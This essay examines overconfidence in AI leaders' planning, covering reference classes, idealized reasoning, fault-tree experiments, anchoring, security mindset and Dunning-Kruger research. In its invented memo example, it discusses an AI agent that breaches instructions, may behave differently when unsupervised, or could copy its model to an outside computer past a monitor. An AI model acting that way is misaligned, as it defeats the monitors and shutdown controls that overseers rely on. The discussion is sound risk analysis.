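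One way to examine an idea is to list what must be true for it to work. For Musk's idea, the builders must be able to make a system care about truth, the system must keep caring as it becomes more capable, its curiosity must lead it to keep people alive, and it must let them live well. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, there is a 41% chance that all four hold. Critics can misuse this arithmetic, because almost any plan looks hopeless if they divide it into enough steps and ignore the chance that the team will change course. The list is more useful for finding the condition that nobody has argued for. In Musk's case that seems to be the last one, since a system could satisfy its curiosity about humans by keeping a few of them in a laboratory.

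Carefully preparing the rest of a plan doesn't make up for a weak essential step. Napoleon, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, spent nearly two years on the logistics of invading Russia. His strategy required a decisive battle before thirty days of supplies ran out, but the Russians didn't give him one.

### Whether AI has a reference class

An AI leader could accept all this about textbooks and payroll systems but argue that AI has no fair reference class, because scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) has made progress unusually predictable.

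This is a good argument about training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls smoothly as computing power grows, so developers can extend the curve. OpenAI said in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Few software managers can forecast a result that well. But this success supports the outside view, because OpenAI used the earlier training runs as its reference class and didn't have to imagine anything going well.

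The argument is weaker for benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but said some abilities remained hard to predict.

Safety has no comparable curve. Two models could predict text equally well but behave very differently when given a task and access to a computer. Researchers also have no agreed measure of whether a system more capable than they are would do what they intend, so they have no past values to extrapolate from. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve alignment, and it can't have based that deadline on a scaling curve.

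Scaling also doesn't predict adoption, which depends on customers, prices and regulators, or dates. A scaling curve relates performance to computing power, so a leader who wants a date must also forecast when the chills will arrive and when the data centre will have electricity. If the data centre opens a year late, the date can be wrong by a year even if the loss forecast is perfect. Data centres are building projects, so a leader can compare their schedules with those of many past projects.

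Kahneman and Tversky suggest a way to find a reference class for something that looks new, which is to change the quantity being forecast. The costs of developing two different technologies may have little in common, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets may be comparable, because planners in both fields make similar mistakes. An AI company could compare its past release dates with the dates it first expected, even if no other company had ever built anything like its models. (A later section covers the full procedure, reference class forecasting.)

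Kahneman and Tversky also concede that some problems are essentially unique, such as predicting when someone will find an effective cure for leukemia. Predicting when someone will know how to make a superintelligence safe looks much more like that than like predicting when a late software project will be released. For a unique problem, a forecaster has to rely on the details of the case, which is a reason to give wide ranges and does not justify a leader's confidence in success. Leaders are also badly placed to judge whether their problem is unique, since Kahneman and Tversky say that detailed knowledge of a case and intense involvement in it can both hide the relevance of other cases.

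The same limits apply to the critics. Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends the outside view for projects broadly similar to earlier ones. In their later essay, he and Soares compare AI leaders to a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses the engineers who write to warn him, and puts the chance of obstacles at 20% at worst. They would trust that figure more from a veteran with statistics on his past bridges. The comparison works well for schedules and budgets, where a new team attempting something unprecedented should expect trouble. It is much less informative about catastrophe, because no record of overruns can supply the probability that a superintelligence would kill people.

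Leaders may fill the gap with an analogy and call it the outside view. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people use the two terms in several senses and that Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 to replace them with less ambiguous ones. An optimist may compare AI to electricity, and a pessimist to the arrival of a more capable species. Each comparison relies on a single case, whereas Fox could at least recall several teams that had attempted the same thing.

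## Starting from the world as it should be and adding corrections

A leader who knows about the planning fallacy can list what might go wrong. That helps, but she can still be overconfident in a subtler way if she assumes that everything not on the list will work as it should.

### The should-universe

Yudkowsky described this habit in a 2008 essay, *Above-Average AI Scientists*. At a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), he had lunch with a man who ran a funded AGI project inside a major corporation. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and plenty of computing power. When Yudkowsky mentioned evolutionary psychology, the man said he didn't believe in evolution because it contradicted the Bible.

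Yudkowsky concluded that he had been wrong to be surprised that the leader of an AGI project was a creationist. He had already noticed that most people with AGI projects fell short of what he thought such people should be, but he still pictured each of them as an ideal researcher with some faults. An ideal researcher would feel the enormous consequences of the work and would make sure he knew how natural minds came about, so creationism looked like a bizarre exception. It no longer did once Yudkowsky asked how someone actually comes to run such a project. The man didn't have to pass a test before starting. He thought it would be exciting to build a thinking machine, believed he had a way to do it, and had probably learned, as most scientists do, that religion has nothing to do with research.

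Yudkowsky uses the term "should-universe" for an imagined world in which things work as common sense says they ought to. One way to live in it is delusional optimism, which he calls "only the least subtle" way. Another is to describe the real world as "the should-universe plus a diff", where a diff is a programmer's list of the differences between two versions of a file. A plainer name for this is ideal-plus-corrections reasoning.

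Suppose a board member asks two leaders whether their AI systems are ready for release. The delusional optimist says everything will be fine. The other leader says that her system sometimes makes up facts, her safety team is two people short, and a supplier is late. All three problems may be real, and she sounds far more realistic, but she may be picturing a system that works perfectly in every other respect. The board member can't tell from her answer, because someone who had examined every part of the system might report the same three problems.

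A leader who thinks this way is also less likely than an optimist to learn from events that she is wrong. A serious failure directly contradicts the optimist's view, but this leader can add it to her list of corrections and leave the rest of her view unchanged.

One lunch can't show how common the habit is, and the story is about how Yudkowsky judged other people, not how leaders judge their projects. A wiki entry, *Living-In-The-Should-Universe*, applies the idea to AGI programmers' own thinking and calls it a general problem. That seems reasonable, since people can idealize a project as easily as a person, but neither text includes data. The essay also ranks researchers by ability, but the argument about the should-universe doesn't depend on those rankings.

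### What the list leaves out

Suppose a project succeeds only if 30 independent conditions all hold, and each has a 97% chance of holding (the numbers are invented). The chance of success is 0.97^30, or about 40%. A leader who has thought of five of the conditions and takes the other 25 for granted gets 0.97^5, or about 86%. She has judged those five correctly, but she has implicitly given every other problem a probability of zero, although she would never say that nothing else could go wrong.

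Listing more conditions lowers her estimate only slowly. She would say 74% with ten conditions and still say 54% with twenty. If she makes all five original conditions certain, she will think success is certain too, but its real chance will have risen only from 40% to 47%.

She could make a general allowance for problems she hasn't thought of, but to get the right answer here, she would have to cut her 86% by more than half. That would probably feel absurd to her, because the problems she knows about are all minor.

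The conditions in a real project are rarely independent, because the quality of the team tends to affect many of them at once. The chance of success is 97% if all 30 conditions hold or fail together, but only 10% if no two ever fail together.

For a case in between, suppose there is a 90% chance that the leader's organization is sound, in which case each condition has a 99% chance of holding. There is a 10% chance that it has some deep weakness, such as managers who discourage bad news, in which case each has a 79% chance. Each condition still has a 97% chance overall, but the chance that all 30 hold is now about 67%. A leader who lists only five of them would estimate 89%, which is too high by 22 points instead of 46.

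Correlation also changes what she should learn from a failure. Suppose one condition fails and she repairs it. If she treats the failure as one more exception, she will think the chance that the other 29 conditions all hold is still 67%. But such failures are much more common in weak organizations. By Bayes' rule, the chance that hers is weak has risen from 10% to 70%, and the chance that the other 29 all hold has fallen to about 22%. Yudkowsky made this mistake when he treated the creationist's belief as an anomaly rather than as evidence about how people in general come to run AGI projects.

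Correlated failures make backup systems less reliable. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. If five independent safeguards each fail in one emergency in ten, all five fail together in one emergency in 100,000. If one emergency in a hundred includes a fire that disables them all, they fail together at least a thousand times as often. An engineer who lists the faults of each safeguard separately could easily miss the fire, because it isn't a fault in any of them.

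Yudkowsky has himself warned against multiplying long strings of probabilities. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump later won. Silver had divided the race into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance at each (van Gelder, *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, 2016). In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects that the probability for each later stage should assume that Trump had already passed the earlier ones, which would have shown him to be a stronger candidate than Silver thought. With chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90% at the six stages, Trump's overall chance would have been about 13%.

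The objection is right, so nobody should take the 40% above as an estimate for any AI project. A real estimate would require checking that each condition is necessary and allowing for what success at one stage reveals about the next. But the objection doesn't excuse the leader with five conditions, because she has no figures for most of them, whereas Silver had considered his stages and made his figures too low.

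### Experiments on missing branches

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. The researchers showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how many of every 100 such failures each branch caused. Some students saw six named branches and others saw three. Every tree also had a branch for "all other problems", and the researchers warned in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

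Students who were properly sensitive to the missing branches would have moved their whole share to "all other problems". The later chapter by Slovic and colleagues gives the results, including those of a repeat with professional mechanics:

| Group and branches left in the shorter tree | Share for "other" with the full tree | Share for "other" with the shorter tree | Share it should have been |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
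| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: battery, fuel, engine | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the missing branches were worth 39 points. The students moved about 6 of those points to "other" and spread the rest over the battery, fuel and engine branches they could see.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. Despite their experience, though, they overlooked more than half of the missing share. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the exact figures are uncertain.

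In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also estimated a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. That result is closer to the leader's error, because her short list makes the whole project look safer.

Unlike the leader in the arithmetic above, people in these experiments gave the missing problems a probability above zero. But the experimenters had given them a box for unlisted problems, which many plans lack, and had told them that it was probably needed.

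Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may not think of the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failing to think of the missing causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that confusion about the branches could add to it. If so, a leader can make the same error with a list she wrote herself, because she can only include the problems that come to mind.

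### Starting points and adjustments

Research on anchoring, the pull of a starting value on a later estimate, offers less direct support. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave students a few seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 but 2,250 for the same numbers in reverse order. The correct answer is 40,320. They proposed that students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little.

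In another experiment Tversky and Kahneman describe, most people chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing it each time, rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven draws have a 48% chance of success and the single draw has 50%. People seem to start from the 90% and come down too little. Tversky and Kahneman connected this to planning, since a plan also needs a series of likely events to all happen.

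A leader who pictures how a project should go supplies her own starting point. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich found evidence that people adjust from starting points they supply themselves. For example, someone working out when George Washington became president may start from 1776, realize that it is too early, and move to a later year. In a 2006 paper, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, they argued that people adjust too little because they stop at the first plausible value. A leader who starts from a perfect launch and subtracts for known problems might likewise stop as soon as the plan looks believable.

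Psychologists now dispute that explanation. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), Röseler, Incerti and colleagues reasoned that if people adjust step by step, those with less time should end up closer to the starting value. They could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants, and propose discarding the current version of the model. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the 2006 work. One failed, and the other had mixed results but still found anchoring itself to be robust. So starting points probably do affect estimates, but it is much less clear why.

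None of these experiments tested AI leaders or people judging their own projects. A leader has more time and knowledge than a student in a marble experiment, but also more reason to want a particular answer. The fault-tree studies are better evidence because the researchers removed items from a list and included people who knew the subject. The anchoring studies apply only by analogy, since a leader's ideal is a whole picture of how things work, not a single number.

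### Assuming that bad news is false

Someone can also notice a serious problem and then decide to reason as if it weren't there. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a clear example. Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Coral, a security expert, tells her that the project has almost no chance of making the drones secure.

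Amber replies that maybe she should "just condition on everything you say being false". She reasons that she is unlikely to win if Coral is right, so any victory would have to come in a world where Coral is wrong. When Coral asks whether she says this often, Amber says she does it whenever victory starts to seem sufficiently unlikely.

Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime. Suppose Amber does it three times, and each discouraging claim has a 30% chance of being false. If the claims are independent, there is a 2.7% chance (0.3³) that all three are false, so the world she is planning for almost certainly isn't the real one.

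Amber's argument has a sensible idea behind it. A chess player who will lose unless her opponent overlooks a threat should play as if he might overlook it. Suppose a bold plan has an 80% chance of working if one discouraging claim is false and no chance if it is true, while a cautious plan has a 10% chance either way. The bold plan has a 24% chance overall, so Amber should choose it. If the bold plan needs all three claims to be false, its chance is only about 2%, and the cautious plan is much better. Someone who assumes the claims are false will think the bold plan has an 80% chance in both cases.

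She can therefore make such an assumption to choose a plan, as long as she remembers how unlikely it was. She also has to ask whether the claims are independent. If all three rest on Coral's judgement, and Coral might be incompetent, the chance that they are all false could be close to 30%.

Amber's wish to win also shapes her beliefs in smaller ways. She hopes a secure product might reach the market sooner than an insecure one, and Coral has to tell her that security takes longer even when the delay would be terrible. An AI company that expected to build superintelligence in two years could similarly assume that alignment would take less than two years because its plan would fail otherwise, but the difficulty of alignment doesn't depend on the company's schedule.

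### One memo written twice

Suppose a company wants its AI agent to run research experiments overnight without supervision. A second AI model, the monitor, will check the agent's actions and raise an alarm if something looks unsafe. The head of the project writes a memo to the board. The table shows each line of the memo, followed by a version rebuilt from what the company has shown to work. The company and its figures are invented.

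| First memo | What the writer takes for granted | Rebuilt memo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent will follow its instructions, although it occasionally misreads one. | Misreading is the only way it goes wrong, and a whole night is like a short test. | In 400 supervised two-hour runs, the agent stayed within its instructions 388 times. We have never run it all night. |
| The monitor will catch unsafe actions, although it struggles with some file types. | It catches everything else. | The monitor caught 41 of 50 unsafe actions that its own builders had planted in old records. |
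| Engineers will respond to alarms, although we still need weekend cover. | Engineers on duty wake up, read the alarm and understand it. | Last month engineers dealt with 34 of 40 night-time alarms before morning. |
| We can shut the agent down at any time, once we update the script for the new computers. | Someone will know when to use the script, and it will work. | We have shut the agent down twice, both times on the old computers. |
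| We will be ready on 1 March, or on 15 March if hiring is slow. | Hiring is the only thing that can delay the launch. | We can continue supervised two-hour runs now. We will set a date for unattended nights after one supervised night and a shutdown test on the new computers. |

The first memo is honest and describes a problem in every line, which a board member might well find reassuring. If the company updates the script, hires weekend staff and fixes the file types, hardly any of the problems listed in the memo will remain, and the board may conclude that the agent is safe to leave alone.

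The rebuilt memo gives the board figures it can calculate with. The agent broke its instructions in 3% of runs, so at five runs a night, the board should expect four or five breaches in the first thirty nights. The monitor catches 82% of unsafe actions, and engineers deal with 85% of alarms before morning, so about 70% of breaches get a response that night. If the runs are independent and these rates carry over, there is about a 75% chance that at least one breach in the first month will go unanswered until morning.

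Whether that is acceptable depends on what a breach could do. A breach that saves a file in the wrong folder can wait until morning, but one that copies the company's model to an outside computer can't. The rebuilt memo doesn't cover what a breach could do, so the board would still have to ask.

The 75% figure is rough and could well be too low. The agent might behave differently when nobody is supervising it, and the monitor's builders may have planted actions that were easy to spot. The rebuilt memo therefore leaves gaps too, but its writer makes claims only about what the company has tried, so a reader has no reason to assume that the untried parts work.

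This way of writing has a drawback, because a company that never went beyond what it had already shown to work could never build anything new. A company can still use the rebuilt memo to decide how far to go next. One supervised night goes a little beyond a supervised two-hour run, whereas a month of unattended nights on new computers makes several large changes at once.

### When an idealized model is sound

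Engineers may object that they often start from an ideal case and add corrections, and that doing so doesn't make them deluded. For example, the textbook formula physicists use for how long a pendulum takes to swing ignores friction and assumes a very small swing.

The formula works because the deviations are small, bounded and tested. If a pendulum swings 20 degrees to either side, the first correction for the size of the swing lengthens the calculated period by about 0.8%, and the next adds about 0.005%. A physicist can therefore show how little accuracy she loses by stopping at the first correction, and anyone with a good timer can check her answer. The leader with five conditions has no such bound on the effect of the 25 she missed.

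A physicist starts from a frictionless pendulum because real pendulums behave almost like one, but a leader may start from an obedient AI system because that is what she wants. Yudkowsky complains that treating the creationist's belief as an anomaly means thinking "as if desirable future outcomes could structure the present".

Yudkowsky makes one exception. It makes sense to describe someone as a departure from an ideal if that person actually has the ideal, and he sees himself as a departure from what an Eliezer Yudkowsky should be. The same could be true of an organization that does more than put its standard on paper. If managers train their staff to the standard, check the work against it and correct what falls short, a list of departures from it may describe the organization quite well.

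Engineers get into trouble when they use corrections without these safeguards. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976. Slovic and colleagues recount that a congressional committee blamed the engineers' misplaced certainty that they had fixed every one of the many serious faults they found while building it. About 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, but engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for a new dam.

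Experts may not know how large the deviations are either. In a 1976 study that Slovic and colleagues describe, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed. Each engineer gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1%. They may all have used similar models, which would make the result less surprising but wouldn't make the models better.

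Forecasts of training loss come close to meeting the standard because developers can test them against earlier runs. A claim that a much more capable system will obey its makers, apart from some known faults, doesn't meet it. Nobody has shown how large the unknown deviations could be, and the makers can't test the system under the conditions that matter most until they build it.

### Starting from certain failure

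Critics can make the opposite mistake by starting from certain failure and treating each success as an exception. Suppose there are 30 independent ways to make a system safe, each with a 3% chance of working, and any one of them is enough. The chance that at least one works is about 60%. A critic who examines only five and assumes nothing else could work would put it at about 14%. Like the leader with five conditions, she gives no weight to what she hasn't thought of.

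The 30 ways to succeed may not be independent. If they all depend on researchers understanding what goes on inside an AI system, and nobody can, they will all fail. A critic who believes this should argue for it directly, because her conclusion then has little to do with the length of the list.

Critics can also exaggerate a project's chance of failure by adding up the ways it could fail. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many possible causes makes the total very large. Suppose a critic lists 20 independent ways for a project to fail and gives each a 5% chance. Adding them gives 100%, but the chance that at least one happens is 64%. If the true chance of each is 2%, that falls to 33%. According to the post, people rarely do this sum and more often say that the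 case for failure is "disjunctive", meaning that many separate routes lead to it, which leaves the exaggeration implicit.

The way a critic divides up the list also affects how likely failure seems. In the fault-tree experiments, people judged the same set of problems to cause about 30% more failures when the researchers showed it as two branches instead of one. Slovic and colleagues also imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about buried nuclear waste by explaining why each possible leak is improbable. Her listeners might instead realize for the first time how many things could go wrong.

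Coral is open to this criticism too. She puts the odds against the drone project at a million to one, although she knows the man who runs it only from Amber's description. Even a fivefold improvement would leave the odds at 200,000 to one, so almost nothing Amber could report about the project would change Coral's advice.

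## Not seeing which skill is missing

Coral gives such extreme odds because she thinks Mr. Topaz, the head of the drone project, lacks a particular skill and would need that same skill to notice it was missing. If that can happen, even an intelligent, honest leader could have no idea that anything was wrong.

### Judging ability above one's own

Yudkowsky had already made a similar argument about ability in general. *Above-Average AI Scientists* opens with a man who was eager to work on making AI safe, but who Yudkowsky thought had no hope of succeeding. The man replied that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would struggle to find anyone. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people have trouble distinguishing levels of ability above their own. If someone can't follow even the first line of two mathematicians' proofs, she can't tell whether the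 proofs are right, so the mathematicians will seem equally good to her.

Yudkowsky's main example is the creationist with the funded AGI project. He doubts that anyone who rejects evolution could understand minds well enough to build one. But the man had no reason to suspect a gap in his knowledge, and his credentials would have satisfied most potential funders. Yudkowsky says that he too greatly overrated himself when he was young, because he compared himself with other people who planned to build AGI. He should have compared himself with someone like Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research.

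The example of the creationist is weaker evidence than it seems. Commenters on the essay pointed to Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for a way of copying DNA but denied that HIV causes AIDS. He did important work in his field despite an error close to it. People can also rank others by an ability they lack themselves when the results are public. A chess beginner who can't follow a grandmaster's reasoning can still read the tournament table. The argument is strongest where nobody has produced results yet, as with making a superintelligence safe.

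### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

Two fictional dialogues from 2017 describe the skill Topaz lacks, security mindset. This is the habit of asking how a system could fail and which assumptions its safety depends on. Yudkowsky takes the term from the security expert Bruce Schneier. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, the character Coral distinguishes security mindset from an easier skill she calls ordinary paranoia, and describes people who have neither.

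She calls these people happy innocents. They picture how a system will work but can't picture it failing, even when asked to. Her example is an amateur who invents a very weak cipher. When asked what could go wrong, he says the encryption is so strong that a user who loses the password will never get the data back.

An ordinary paranoid imagines attacks and blocks them. To protect a file of passwords, she hides it in a part of the disk that is hard to read, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. She could hide seven keys in seven places, but one bug that lets an attacker read the disk directly could expose them all, much as one fire disabled all five cooling systems at Browns Ferry.

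Someone with a security mindset notices that these defences all assume an attacker can't read the disk, and looks for a design that doesn't need that assumption. She stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what he types and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who steals the file of hashes still can't log in with it. She protects the file anyway, in case the hash has a flaw.

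Yudkowsky applies the same idea to AI. When someone told him that an AI system running overnight was unlikely to improve itself very fast, he answered that its builders shouldn't have to guess. They could make the system stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval. The stopping mechanism might still fail, but safety would no longer depend on the builders being right about how fast the system would improve.

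A leader can't learn from ordinary testing that she lacks this skill. A one-kilobyte input can take about 10^2400 forms. Coral supposes that 10^100 of them make a program misbehave. A tester who tried a billion random inputs a second wouldn't expect to find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program can search for one deliberately. So someone without the skill could get test results as good as an expert's.

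### Why an adviser can't repair the project

In the second dialogue, Amber worries that someone might fool the drones into handing over money. When she raised this with Topaz, he said that of course the company would not program the drones to give money to just anyone. He described only what he intended the drones to do, although she had asked what a thief could make them do. Coral takes this as a sign that he lacks even ordinary paranoia.

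Amber points out that he worries about a competitor reaching the market first. Coral thinks this is a much more common kind of fear and doesn't show whether he can imagine his own system going wrong. His real advances in drone technology don't reassure her either, because security skill seems to be separate from both general intelligence and programming ability.

Amber suggests appointing an adviser on robustness who reports to the chief technology officer. MIRI objects that nobody can add security to a finished system as a separate part. The builders have to take care over everything an attacker can reach and everything connected to it. An adviser without authority would have to win an argument about each part with a boss who sees no reason for delay. Coral expects the careful version to take at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less.

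Amber's own instructions suggest how those arguments would go. She asks Coral to be gentle, avoid attacks that sound far-fetched, begin with cheap changes and propose nothing that would slow the project down. Advice that met all these conditions might please Topaz while leaving the drones just as easy to rob. Coral thinks that the expert has to be at least a cofounder whom the other founders trust. (Outside reviewers with the power to stop a launch are another possibility, which a later section considers.)

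Replacing Topaz wouldn't necessarily help, because the investors would choose his successor. Coral borrows the investor Paul Graham's argument that people with good taste in design can recognize it in others, but most chief executives lack the taste to tell who has it. A company that tries to hire another Steve Jobs therefore gets someone who is good at playing the part. Similarly, investors who want a security expert may choose a sober-looking candidate who boasts that his system rejects more than nine thousand common passwords.

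Coral's evidence is that many websites require passwords to have capital letters, numbers and punctuation. They accept "Password1!" but reject four random words, which are much harder to guess. She thinks the rule impresses customers and investors because they don't know any better.

The password rule doesn't prove that the skill is missing, though. It is easier to program than a measure of how guessable a password is, and a company that loses little when someone breaks into a customer's account has little reason to do better. Somebody on the staff may know the rule is silly but gain nothing by fixing it. Making companies pay for breaches could help if weak incentives are the problem, but it wouldn't give Topaz a skill he lacks.

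Investors who can't assess a leader's skill themselves can also rely on an expert's reputation. Coral suggests finding a leader whom Schneier vouches for. This can work in computer security, where experts have spent decades publicly breaking one another's systems. An investor in an AI company would have more trouble deciding whom to ask, because experts disagree about how hard alignment is and what would count as solving it.

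### The logistic success curve

Amber argues that even raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that hard work doesn't add percentage points like that. It multiplies the odds, so the effect on the probability depends on where the project starts. If *x* is the log-odds of success, the probability is

1/(1 + e^−*x*).

This is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Multiplying the odds by five always adds about 1.6 to *x*, which changes the probability a lot in the middle of the curve but hardly at all near either end.

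Coral hopes for at most a fivefold improvement, and only if she is very polite and manages to teach Topaz a few tips. The first row of the table shows what that improvement would do for his project, and the other rows show what it would do for other projects.

| Chance before | Odds against, before | Odds against, after | Chance after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 to 1 | 200,000 to 1 | 0.0005% |
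| 1% | 99 to 1 | 19.8 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 15% | 5.7 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 47% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 83% |
| 99% | 0.01 to 1 | 0.002 to 1 | 99.8% |

The curve alone doesn't justify Coral's conclusion that people should put their effort into projects that already have a reasonable chance and give up on those like Topaz's. After six fivefold improvements, his project would still have less than a 2% chance of success, but after nine it would have about 66%. The early work would look useless to anyone watching the percentage, even though the later gains depended on it. Coral's advice is right only if Topaz will never accept more than a few tips.

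Coral also admits that Amber may have described him wrongly but doesn't allow for this in her odds. Suppose there is a 5% chance that he is much better than he sounds and that his project has a 15% chance of success. The overall chance is then about 0.75%, or 7,500 times Coral's figure. If a conversation improved the odds of the better project fivefold, the overall chance would rise to about 2.3%, which would make the conversation well worthwhile.

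### Kruger and Dunning's experiments

The best-known evidence that people can't see their own incompetence is *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999). Kruger and Dunning had 65 Cornell students rate how funny 30 jokes were, and compared the ratings with those of professional comedians. The students then guessed how they ranked among Cornell students at recognizing what is funny. The weakest quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average (better than about 12% of the group) but placed themselves at the 58th. The strongest quarter placed themselves too low. Across tests of humour, grammar and logic, the weakest quarter again averaged the 12th percentile and placed themselves at the 62nd.

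Kruger and Dunning proposed that weak students suffer a dual burden, because the knowledge they need to avoid a mistake, such as a rule of grammar, is also what they need to spot it. In line with this, students who were weak at grammar were also worse at grading other people's answers, and training in logic helped poor performers see their limitations.

Critics reply that the main pattern would appear even if weak students were no worse than others at judging their own skill. Suppose nobody has any idea of their rank and everyone guesses the 66th percentile, the average guess in the joke study. The weakest quarter, at about the 12th percentile, would overrate themselves by 54 points, while the strongest quarter, at about the 88th, would underrate themselves by 22. Part of the pattern is regression to the mean, in which people with extreme scores tend to make less extreme guesses because guesses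 are only loosely related to scores. The rest comes from people's general tendency to think they are better than average.

Kruger and Dunning had anticipated the point about regression, and answered that regression alone would make the strongest students as wrong about themselves as the weakest. That is true, but the better-than-average effect can explain why the weakest students were further off.

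In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues tested the dual burden more directly by having 151 students and former students solve puzzles made of shapes. They measured skill on one set of puzzles and self-assessment on another, so that bad luck on a single test couldn't make someone look both unskilled and overconfident. Less skilled participants still overrated themselves more. But when participants rated their confidence after each answer, poor performers were less confident than good ones. Poor performers were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though no worse than their limited grasp of the puzzles would predict. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that their results refute the dual-burden explanation, and they suggest that the classic pattern is a statistical artefact that reveals little about how well people monitor themselves.

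*Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, a paper on how people judge their own looks, argues that the grading and training experiments count against the statistical explanation. Even so, these studies give little support to the popular idea that the least competent people are the most confident.

The argument about Topaz needs only the weaker claim that people who are bad at a task have less basis for judging whether it has gone well. The puzzle results fit that claim, but neither team studied anyone like Topaz, who is very good at one thing and may assume he is good at a related one.

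### Yudkowsky's six years

Yudkowsky gives himself as an example in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In 1997 he proposed ways to build an AI. He believed that if humanity survived long enough, intelligence greater than human would arrive and would be too smart to go wrong. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of making an AI friendly to people, but he didn't stop. He says he accepted that he might fail the way a teenager who won't wear a seat belt accepts that cars crash.

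He changed his mind in late 2002. By then he understood optimization (roughly, how a process steers towards some of many possible outcomes) well enough to conclude that his 1997 proposals would have been fatal. He had gone six years without updating his beliefs, and had used some of that time to construct careful arguments for accepting the risk of a fundamental mistake. He also thinks he avoided saying "I'm not ready" because AGI researchers lost status by admitting it.

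*Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, describes a visit Yudkowsky made in 2000 to Goertzel's company, which was trying to build AGI. Yudkowsky urged the company to think hard about safety and perhaps to stop. He also showed Goertzel a programming language he was developing to create AGI himself. He could evidently see the danger in someone else's project while still pursuing his own.

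This is one person's account, written six years after the event, and it supports a view he was already arguing for. Nobody built the 1997 designs, so nobody can check what they would have done. But if the account is accurate, it is a good example of someone who needed to learn more before he could see what he had been missing. It also suggests that people can acquire the skill, since he says he lacked it in 1997 and had it by the end of 2002.

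A reader asked how much these failures had reduced Yudkowsky's confidence in his current thinking. He replied that they had raised the standard an idea must meet before he would rely on it, and had kept him from writing any code. That is better evidence of caution than a humble tone. It shows that he became more careful about building AI, but not necessarily about judging other people.

### Whether the critics can judge

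Goertzel, who once headed research at Yudkowsky's institute, accuses him of swinging between "only I can build safe AGI" and the view that anyone who builds it will kill everyone. The quoted words are Goertzel's paraphrase, and Yudkowsky changed his mind in 2002, which could explain some of the swing.

"Ben G", apparently Goertzel, raised a better objection in a comment under *Above-Average AI Scientists*. He suggested that Yudkowsky may be good at recognizing people who think like him but poor at recognizing other kinds of ability. If people can't judge abilities they lack, neither can Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky answered that he was drawing only broad distinctions, and that nobody can fake mathematical ability in a conversation about mathematics. That seems right, but such a conversation wouldn't show who could run an AI project safely.

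Amber puts the same challenge to Coral, asking whether Coral's high opinion of herself might be the Dunning-Kruger effect. Coral warns timid people not to give up on developing the skill, and says the overconfident will ignore any advice to be modest. This may be sensible, but it doesn't explain how Coral knows that she has the skill herself.

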